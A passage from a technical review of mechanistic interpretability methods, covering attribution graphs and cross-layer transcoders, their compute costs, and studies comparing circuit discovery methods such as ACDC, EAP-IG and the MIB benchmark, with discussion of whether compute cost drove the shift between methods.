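Two later studies examined how closely the substitute matched the original in other settings. *DifFRACT* (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model, and compared their predictions with the effects of switching off features in the original model. Its results were comparable to those of Ameisen and colleagues, although the tests were not identical and the target features came from its own case studies.

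*Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a language model's weights but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. The error nodes accounted for most of what the transcoder could no longer explain, so a researcher who checked only completeness might have missed the problem.

### What frozen attention leaves out

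An attribution graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it, because the attention weights are fixed in advance. This omission matters little when attention only carries out an obvious step, but Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which the omission made the graphs essentially useless.

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer comes from the earlier word "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, which is how the model found that word, probably by attending to what had followed "Aunt" before. Work on attention heads had already explained this mechanism in small models, so in this case the newer method explains less than the older one.

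Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer to the letter B in the question, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. In further experiments, the researchers found features that mark the correct option, and they suspect that attention uses these features to pick the letter.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, the names of well-known people suppress Haiku's features for declining to answer. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know about these features already or compare the prompt with one about an unknown person. On unusual text, error nodes can dominate the graph almost completely. This happened with a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the graph could not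 show what had triggered the refusal.

### The cost of a transcoder and of a graph

Cross-layer transcoders are large because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train them on two open models from Google. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source training library, reports an actual training run on a smaller model from Meta.

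| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million | 0.3 billion | 136 (measured) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 (estimated) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 (estimated) |

The transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B has roughly 20 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as the model. Training it took 17 hours on eight GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. At half the GPUs' rated speed, which is the speed used in the estimates for Gemma, the arithmetic would take only about 20 GPU-hours. A group without Anthropic's engineering might therefore need much longer than the table shows.

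The compute estimate for Gemma 2 9B is about three and a half times what Bhaskar and colleagues needed to find one circuit in CodeLlama-13B with Edge Pruning. The transcoder works for any prompt, so it could take less total compute than Edge Pruning after a few circuits, although the two methods produce different kinds of circuit.

Anthropic trained its 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku on about 16 billion tokens. If Haiku had the same width and depth as Gemma 2 9B, this would take about 32 times the compute, or some 120,000 GPU-hours. Haiku's size is not public, but most academic groups could not train a transcoder this large.

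Each graph then needs one backward pass per active feature, which computes all the edges into that feature. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 88 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt needs about 900 backward passes. This is hundreds of times as many as edge attribution patching uses, but exact patching of every pair of those features would take hundreds of thousands of runs. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and follow only the most influential features.

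Researchers also have to label the features and group similar ones by hand, which takes a lot of time. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering the features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed a way to automate the grouping.

### Cheaper training and open tools

Anthropic released its code for computing the graphs as an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed as Anthropic Fellows. The library also displays the graphs and lets users change features to test a hypothesis. It needs a trained transcoder, however, and Anthropic has not released its code for training them. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts a joint report in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode replicate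 and extend the method.

Draye and colleagues wrote CLT-Forge to fill this gap. It divides the features among several GPUs, since a large transcoder doesn't fit on one. It also compresses the stored activations, which reduced the storage for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to 4, though storing them in 8 bits introduced an error of 12.5%. Once few enough features are active, it switches to a sparse computation like that of Gao and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues had estimated that this kind of computation could reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but had not implemented it.

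Separate transcoders for each layer have far fewer parameters than cross-layer transcoders with the same number of features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used them to trace circuits in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that processes images and text. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did as well or better for the same training compute.

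Circuits of neurons, like those in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, need no trained dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues expect attribution graphs of neurons to give useful insights too, but in their own comparison, neurons did clearly worse than either kind of transcoder on interpretability and on how well a sparse set of neurons or features reproduced the model.

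## Tests of cheap circuits against exact ones, 2024 to 2026

Most comparisons of circuit methods come from papers that propose one of the methods, and each paper uses its own tasks, circuit sizes and scores. Starting in 2024, several studies compared the methods under the same conditions or examined the scores. Their results differ on whether gradient methods find worse circuits than exact patching does, and several of the faults they found affect both approaches.

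### How the ablation changes the score

Researchers test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model, which means replacing its values with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Miller and colleagues list six choices this involves, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which values to put in, and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

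The score of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect objects depends heavily on the ablation method. They ablated nodes, using averages at specific token positions, and the circuit scored 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score was well over 100%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, so the second test fits their claim better. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from another prompt instead of averages, and when every token position was ablated instead of specific ones.

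A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

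Another example is the task of recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, tested on Pythia-2.8B. An empty circuit, in which every component's values are replaced, is right about 33% of the time when the replacements are average values, the same as guessing. Its accuracy is 0% when the replacements come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those values point to a wrong answer.

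Miller and colleagues do not regard any single kind of ablation as correct. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name comes next, so a circuit tested this way has to include the parts that compute it. Replacing them with averages over prompts that all call for a name preserves that information. The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task, and it affects a circuit's score whether the circuit was found with exact patches or gradients.

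### A shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed the prompts, their corrupted versions and the scoring so that methods could be compared on the same terms. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and answering school science questions from an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit for identifying indirect objects.

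The benchmark is the source of CPR and CMD, the measures that Mondorf and colleagues used for their trained masks. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, they are

$$CPR = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad CMD = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Mueller and colleagues estimate both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

The table gives CMD (lower is better) for some of the tasks. The last column gives the AUC for finding the known circuit's edges (higher is better).

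| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, indirect objects | Llama, hard science | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
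| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The information flow routes method uses no patching and keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input. The learned masks come from uniform gradient sampling.

Exact patching took too long on Gemma and Llama, and the masks needed too much memory. The benchmark therefore has no exact results to compare the gradient methods with for models with more than half a billion parameters.

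Where Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching, it was narrowly the best method on GPT-2 small but much worse than the gradient methods on Qwen. On the known circuit it did worse than random scores. They suggest two reasons. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it was slow, and measuring each edge separately may not predict what happens when many edges change at once. EAP also scores each edge separately, so the second reason does not explain why EAP did better. If using fewer prompts caused the poor results, exact patching did worse because it was slow, not because its measurements were wrong. Gradient scores can also pick up redundant components that an exact patch misses.

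EAP-IG with blended inputs did best overall, but only slightly better than plain EAP. Its CMD averages 0.07 across the eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 0.08 for EAP. Most of the difference comes from the indirect object task in Qwen, and without that combination the two methods are about equal.

The kind of ablation mattered more. On GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 when it used corrupted values to find the circuit and 0.29 when it used averages. The final test also used corrupted values, which gave the first version an advantage.

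In the 2025 shared task based on this benchmark, Mondorf and colleagues got their best results by combining trained masks with gradient scores.

CMD may not distinguish methods well at the sizes that matter most, those a person could hope to interpret. It gives every percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so circuits with half or more of the edges account for half of the score. A method whose circuits were useless at every size up to 2% and perfect from 5% upwards would still have a nearly perfect CMD of about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's on GPT-2 small. In that model, 2% is about 650 edges, more than twice as many as in the manual circuit for Greater-Than.

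### ACDC against EAP-IG in five Pythia models

The benchmark's exact patching is a plain sweep, and its comparison did not include ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) compares ACDC directly with EAP-IG on a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the second occurrence of the first five.

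The researchers drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency, plus a control that mixed the bands. They took three samples for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC on each sample with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Each run took between 80 seconds and 3.5 hours on an A100, and the whole procedure took about 736 GPU-hours.

They then scored the edges with EAP-IG, using ten steps, and kept as many of the top-scoring edges as the ACDC circuit had. They also tried larger EAP-IG circuits. The table shows the average accuracy of each type of circuit.

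| Model | Edges kept by ACDC | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same size | EAP-IG accuracy, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 (1.5 times the edges) |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 (2 times) |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 (3 times) |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 (3 times) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 (5 times) |

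In the four larger models, ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. This gap looks hard to reconcile with EAP-IG's first place in the benchmark.

Circuit size explains part of the conflict. The ACDC circuits for Pythia-1.4B contain less than 3% of the edges, and a method that failed completely up to that size would add only about 0.03 to its CMD. But EAP-IG also did badly at larger sizes, needing 14–27% of all edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy in the three largest models. A faithfulness curve that rose so slowly would give a CMD above 0.1, but EAP-IG scored 0.08 or less on eight of the benchmark's eleven combinations.

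A second possible cause is disconnected edges. The researchers kept the highest-scoring edges without checking that they formed paths from the input to the output. One missing edge can disable many others, as it did for plain EAP on subject–verb agreement. ACDC is less prone to this problem because removing a vital edge would immediately raise the divergence. If disconnection is the main cause, the gap comes more from the rule for choosing edges than from the gradients. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions the problem but does not test how much of the gap a better rule would close, such as the greedy one that Hanna and colleagues used.

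Source-level tests can also make circuits look better than they are. An edge-level test keeps clean values only on the circuit's own edges, while a source-level test keeps them on every edge that leaves a node in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. The researchers compared the two tests on the edges ACDC had selected in all five conditions. Accuracy was 0.12–0.62 in the edge-level test and 0.51–0.99 in the source-level test, with the largest gap, 0.85, in Pythia-1.4B. However, they did not make this comparison on EAP-IG's edges. The benchmark counts individual edges, so source-level testing probably does not explain EAP-IG's high rank there.

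The two studies also measured different things. The benchmark compares the logits of two answers, while the copying test requires the right word to beat every other token in the vocabulary. A circuit can easily favour the right answer over one alternative and still fail the copying test. The choice of circuit size also favoured ACDC, because the researchers picked thresholds at which ACDC gave good circuits and then held EAP-IG to the resulting number of edges.

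*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite. It matched each method's circuits to the size of an existing reference circuit. On the indirect-object task, where the circuits had 963 edges, EAP-IG's circuits gave the same answer as the model on 98.1% of test prompts and ACDC's on 94.7%. EAP-IG was ahead on 12 of the 14 tasks, including all ten in small models with known circuits. This time the size of ACDC's circuits was set in advance, and its runs were limited to 30 minutes each.

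EAP-IG is therefore not generally worse than ACDC, even for small circuits, but it can fail badly on a particular task. A good benchmark score does not rule out such a failure, so a researcher has to test the circuit at the size they intend to interpret.

### Different circuits that do the same job

The 75 ACDC circuits also differed from one another. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different samples of the same frequency band shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, and two circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

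*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found no reliable evidence for that. A circuit from one sample worked about equally well on another sample of the same band, with an accuracy ratio between 0.99 and 1.02. Adding the edges found in only one band's circuits to the edges shared by all conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

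To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, while repeated runs on the same rule shared 79%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

ACDC uses exact patches, so approximation does not explain this instability. When several edges can do the same job, ACDC keeps some and removes others based on tiny differences in the divergence. The researchers recommend running it at least three times on different samples and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but three runs triple the compute, which matters much more for ACDC than for a gradient method.

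### Three kinds of variance

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* separates three ways in which EAP-IG's results vary, and each has a different cause.

A new sample of the same kind of prompt can give a different circuit, partly because of how EAP-IG estimates effects from gradients. It multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, as if the activation changed by the same amount at each step. Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 0.1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 2. EAP-IG gives 1 × 1.05 = 1.05. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29.

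According to the paper, this difference explains why CEAP's circuits were more stable across samples in tests on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. But a better estimate cannot remove all of the variance, because ACDC's circuits also change from sample to sample.

The second kind appears when the prompts express the same task in different words. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits for single prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap. The paper concludes that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a search may never find one complete circuit for a task. Training models to have mostly zero weights increased the overlap between templates, but it increased the overlap between unrelated tasks by a similar amount, so it did not clearly help.

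This variance would probably affect exact patching as well. Franco and colleagues found template-dependent circuits with ACC++, which uses neither patching nor gradient estimates of patch effects. But the ACDC study shows that low overlap between circuits does not by itself prove that a model works in two different ways. Testing whether a circuit for one version of a task works on another gives stronger evidence.

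The third kind is variation in a circuit's score from prompt to prompt. In one example, a circuit with 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, but larger circuits for the same prompt missed it by as much as about 80. Such extreme values occur mostly because faithfulness is the circuit's change in score divided by the full model's, which can be very small. If the model's score changes by 0.01 between the corrupted and the clean prompt and the circuit's changes by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, which is off by 20. If the model's score changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60, the gap between the changes is still 0.20, but faithfulness is off by only 0.25.

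Miller and colleagues found outlier scores of tens of thousands of percent for the manual indirect-object circuit and took the wide spread as a warning about the circuit. The later explanation is more reassuring because it attributes at least the most extreme values to the score itself. Circuits found by exact patching therefore have the same problem.

### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

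Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits carry over between versions of a task. They first mixed addition with entity binding, two tasks that clearly need different circuits. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in each box and then has to name the object in a given box.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of prompts from the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, matching or beating the separate circuits. Nearly all its edges were also in at least one of them. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues got similar results with EAP and exact patching, so the problem comes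 from averaging over the prompts rather than from the gradient estimate.

They then wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. For example, indirect-object prompts could mention three people instead of two. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version and tested whether it transferred to other versions. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other version's own circuit by more than random variation would explain.

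Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for prompts that ask about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are ambiguous, because one version in a pair may need everything the other needs and more. The 7 that transferred in neither are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

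This part of the study used only EAP-IG, so some failures may come from edges that it scored inaccurately. Exact patching would not remove the underlying problem, though. If two versions need different edges, a search run on only one version has no basis for keeping edges that only the other needs.

The results are compatible with the finding that different ACDC circuits do the same job, because the copying task varied only the frequency of the words, while Rai and colleagues varied the form of the problem. As a remedy, they propose grouping prompts by edge scores before the search and finding one circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms that still need testing.

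### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In all these comparisons, the more faithful of two circuits counts as the better one. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption with pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts, then checked how often each circuit matched the model's answer on other prompts. For Greater-Than, they instead checked whether the answer was a valid later year. If the more faithful circuit did worse on the second test, they counted the pair as misranked.

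The first pairs of circuits came from randomly swapping edges or heads in known circuits, without any search method. When the replacement values came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs on four tasks in ordinary language models. When the replacement values were zeros, it misranked 53.4% of the Greater-Than pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

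They then compared circuits that the same method found in different runs. The table covers the same four tasks, with values from other prompts as replacements.

| Method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Learned edge masks | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small, and each test used only 100 prompts, so some of these reversals are probably noise between circuits of nearly equal quality. Others arise because the two tests measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.48 and 0.52 has a divergence of only 0.01 but picks the wrong name, while one that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 picks the right name but has a divergence of 0.41. Switching to the logit difference did not solve the problem, since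 it misranked 16.4% of pairs across the four methods.

Geng and colleagues trace part of the problem to the ablation, which replaces the circuit's inputs from the rest of the model with values that do not fit the current prompt. A circuit may score well because these values disrupt it less, rather than because it describes the model better.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a percentage point. They restored the model's original values on some of the ablated connections, without changing either circuit. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a set of connections whose restoration made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so the high success rate is partly due to the search. Still, in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections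 they could choose from was enough.

Exact patching does not protect against this fault. ACDC measures the effect of each removal exactly, but in a model where many other values are already corrupted. A misleading score can therefore misdirect the search as well as the final choice between circuits.

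## How far compute cost explains the change of methods

The compute that exact patching needs may be only part of why researchers moved away from it. A method can also succeed by winning what Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, calls the hardware lottery, which means it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Most of the algorithms behind them existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poorly suited to the matrix multiplications they rely on. The networks became popular only after researchers began to train them on GPUs, which manufacturers had built for graphics. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, two processor cores and four GPUs were enough for the same task. Software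 also held neural networks back. LISP and Prolog, the main AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, suited logic-based research but were awkward for neural networks.

If the idea holds for circuit discovery, methods built from large matrix multiplications should displace methods built from many small runs in sequence, even if the small runs need less arithmetic. ACDC fits this prediction. Its search of GPT-2 Small needs about 1/24 of the arithmetic of training one sparse autoencoder, but takes hours instead of minutes. Gradient scores, learned masks and autoencoders also run on existing software for training networks. Syed and colleagues point out that all the gradients their method needs come from one ordinary backward pass in PyTorch, a standard training library.

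Autoencoders are an imperfect fit for AI hardware. Ordinary GPU code computes every feature even though few are active, so Google DeepMind needed special sparse code to train the largest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2. It also had to split their weights across many chips. Researchers who chose methods only for how well they suit the hardware would have avoided this work.

A hardware lottery also implies that the losing method may have been as good as the winner. Tests of ACDC against EAP-IG have mixed results, so they don't settle this. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. It is equally hard to know how many researchers would have kept using exact patching if fast code for it had existed in 2023. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), which applies the hardware lottery idea to generative AI, adds that such a lottery can speed up research by concentrating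 effort on approaches that are practical now.

### Reasons for using gradients

The researchers who introduced gradient methods gave compute cost as their reason. Nanda writes that the main reason to care about attribution patching is that it is fast and scales well. Syed and colleagues object that ACDC needs another forward pass for every measurement, and Kramár and colleagues say exhaustive patching takes too much compute to be practical for the largest models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, gives the same explanation and adds that attribution patching needs less human supervision.

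Nanda's second reason was that linear estimates are easy to code, reason about and build on. This would have made the method attractive even to someone with unlimited compute.

Compute cost explains the switch from patching to gradients better than it explains the method changes before and after. ACDC was meant to save researchers' time, though it used more compute than manual patching. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which needs about four times as much compute as EAP, to make circuits more faithful.

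Researchers' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of why methods changed. Speed is easy to measure, so it is a convenient argument for a new method. And later users of a method may have had different reasons from its developers.

### Reasons for using sparse autoencoders

The founding reports on sparse autoencoders give a different reason: superposition makes neurons hard to interpret. The earliest, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, adds that standard methods for extracting features find at most as many directions as the activation vector has dimensions, and a model may represent more features than that.

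In its report, Conjecture, an AI safety company, discusses compute cost only in relation to the choice of algorithm and dictionary size. It describes the autoencoder as one of the simplest and most scalable methods of its kind. On artificial data with known features, dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still recovered almost all the features. But Conjecture warns that larger dictionaries need more compute, so researchers can't make them arbitrarily large just to be safe.

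Bricken and colleagues come closest to justifying features by compute cost. They point out that the space of possible activations grows exponentially with model size, and they see no way to understand or search it without first splitting it into independent parts. Faster hardware would not solve this, because no realistic increase in speed keeps up with exponential growth.

Autoencoders were first used alongside exact search, not as a replacement for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used ACDC to choose features for the indirect object task. The researchers measured the effect of each feature in a layer separately on 50 prompts, then patched the features in the order that ACDC gave. They needed fewer patches to change the model's answer with these features than with directions from principal component analysis, an older method.

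By April 2024, two large teams were trying to manage compute cost. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) says that training autoencoders on larger models takes a lot of compute, and reports experiments on how best to divide a compute budget between more features and more training steps. In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to study the basic science of autoencoders. In one experiment, the team replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. This shows how good a dictionary is when a weak encoder does not limit it, but it takes more compute.

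These teams could have chosen cheaper methods if low cost had been their priority. According to Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma Scope 2, a full set of autoencoders remains costly compared with linear classifiers or steering vectors (directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour). The first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). In announcing Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) justified the project by what researchers could study with it, such as jailbreaks and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

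Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority in 2025 because of the autoencoders' poor results, though they also noted that linear classifiers require little compute.

Researchers adopted features because they wanted parts they could interpret. Compute then affected how they searched for connections between features, because there were far too many pairs to patch one by one and they needed to use gradients instead.

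### Arithmetic, waiting time, memory and labour

"Compute cost" can refer to several things, including the amount of arithmetic and the waiting time, and these favour different methods. The arithmetic by itself makes exact patching impractical only in large models. On GPT-2 Small, the problem was waiting time, since the version of ACDC that Bhaskar and colleagues ran took hours and EAP took seconds. Someone could try several prompts and metrics in an afternoon with EAP, but not with that version of ACDC.

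Memory is the main obstacle to using learned masks such as those in Edge Pruning. This may be one reason gradient scores are more common on models with billions of parameters, even though masks also make good use of a GPU.

Dictionaries bring back some of the labour that ACDC was meant to save, because somebody has to interpret thousands of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used GPT-4 to describe features, and tested each description by how well a model could use it to predict the feature's activations. The researchers chose this approach because it could handle thousands of features.

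### Larger models, free tools and a small field

Syed and colleagues wanted to study larger models because those are the ones most people use. This motive is consistent with the compute-cost explanation because it explains why compute cost became a problem. If researchers had stayed with GPT-2 Small, better software could have made exact patching feasible.

Ready-made tools are a stronger alternative explanation. Nanda published attribution patching with a notebook that runs it in TransformerLens, his library for inspecting models. The page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, a set of dictionaries for one Gemma model, shows how to load them with a few lines of code in another library, SAELens. People who download a dictionary don't need the compute to train it. Lieberum and colleagues released theirs because the cost of training a full set limited research outside industry. The availability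 of ready-made dictionaries probably also explains why several studies of autoencoders in 2026 used Gemma models. Hooker counts software as part of the hardware lottery, so the success of these tools supports her idea, but it is not evidence that users chose a method because it needed little compute.

The field was also small enough for a few people to shape it. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. The estimate, from a hiring notice, leaves out students and part-time researchers, who have written many of the papers on circuits.

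Several of the methods share researchers. Conmy worked on ACDC, EAP and both versions of Gemma Scope. Nanda developed attribution patching and worked on AtP*, transcoders and both versions of Gemma Scope. The interests of a few researchers may therefore explain part of the order in which the methods appeared. Those interests are hard to separate from compute cost, because the same people wrote that exact patching was too slow.

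### What researchers used in 2026

No one seems to have published a count of how many studies use each method. Individual papers show what is possible and what their authors thought took too much compute, but not what is typical.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how models predict whether a person or a thing should come next. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" by a thing. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) looked for the connections through which an irrelevant number in a prompt affects a model's answer. The table compares the choices in these two papers with those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studied copying.

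| Study | Models | Method | What cost limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punzo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and three models with 3–4 billion parameters | EAP-IG | Did not use EAP-GP, which is about five times slower |
| Owusu and colleagues | Four models with 7–8 billion parameters | Attribution patching and integrated gradients, on nodes and on edges | Used 4 orders of the answer options per question, compared with 20 in tests of behaviour alone |
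| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | ACDC | Limited the number of repeated searches and thresholds |

The last study is the clearest evidence that compute cost alone doesn't explain the choice of method. It used ACDC, despite needing about a month of GPU time, because EAP-IG's circuits were much less accurate on its task. It used the AutoCircuit library because the original ACDC code failed on Pythia models. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how long such a search takes. Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads than the smaller Pythia-410M, so it has only 10,009 edges, compared with 80,581.

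Compute cost limited Punzo and colleagues' choice of method. They accepted the extra compute that EAP-IG needs over EAP, but considered EAP-GP too slow for comparing several models.

By a rough estimate, the number of operations alone would not have ruled out exact patching for Punzo and colleagues. They used 500 prompt pairs to find each circuit, with prompts about seven tokens long. By the edge formulas given earlier, a model with 28 layers of 24 heads, such as Llama 3.2 3B, has about 690,000 edges. Patching every edge on every pair would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which an H100 at its rated speed could do in under four hours. EAP-IG needs about 1/43,000 as many operations. The main obstacle to exact patching would have been the existing software, which runs far below the rated speed.

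The same estimate is much larger for the study by Owusu and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.6 million edges by the same formulas, and each prompt contains a question with nine answer options. If a prompt has 150 tokens, patching every edge on 400 pairs would take 16 days on an H100 running at its rated speed. That would cover only one model and one type of irrelevant number, and the study examined four models with two types each. At this scale, compute cost explains the change of methods even if the software is perfectly efficient.

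Both teams tested the faithfulness of their finished circuits with real interventions. Owusu and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits recovered the effect better than EAP's in seven of eight comparisons, and that both did better than methods that rank nodes. Punzo and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. They also repeated the search on three samples, tested whether the circuits were necessary, and compared them with random sets of edges, which recovered almost none of the behaviour.

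Testing a whole circuit takes only about one forward pass per prompt, so researchers can do it on any model they can run. But unlike the exact patches of single components that Nanda and Kramár et al. had recommended, this test can't show which parts of the circuit are unnecessary. This matters for the circuits that Punzo and colleagues found, since three of the four contain 7–13% of the model's edges.
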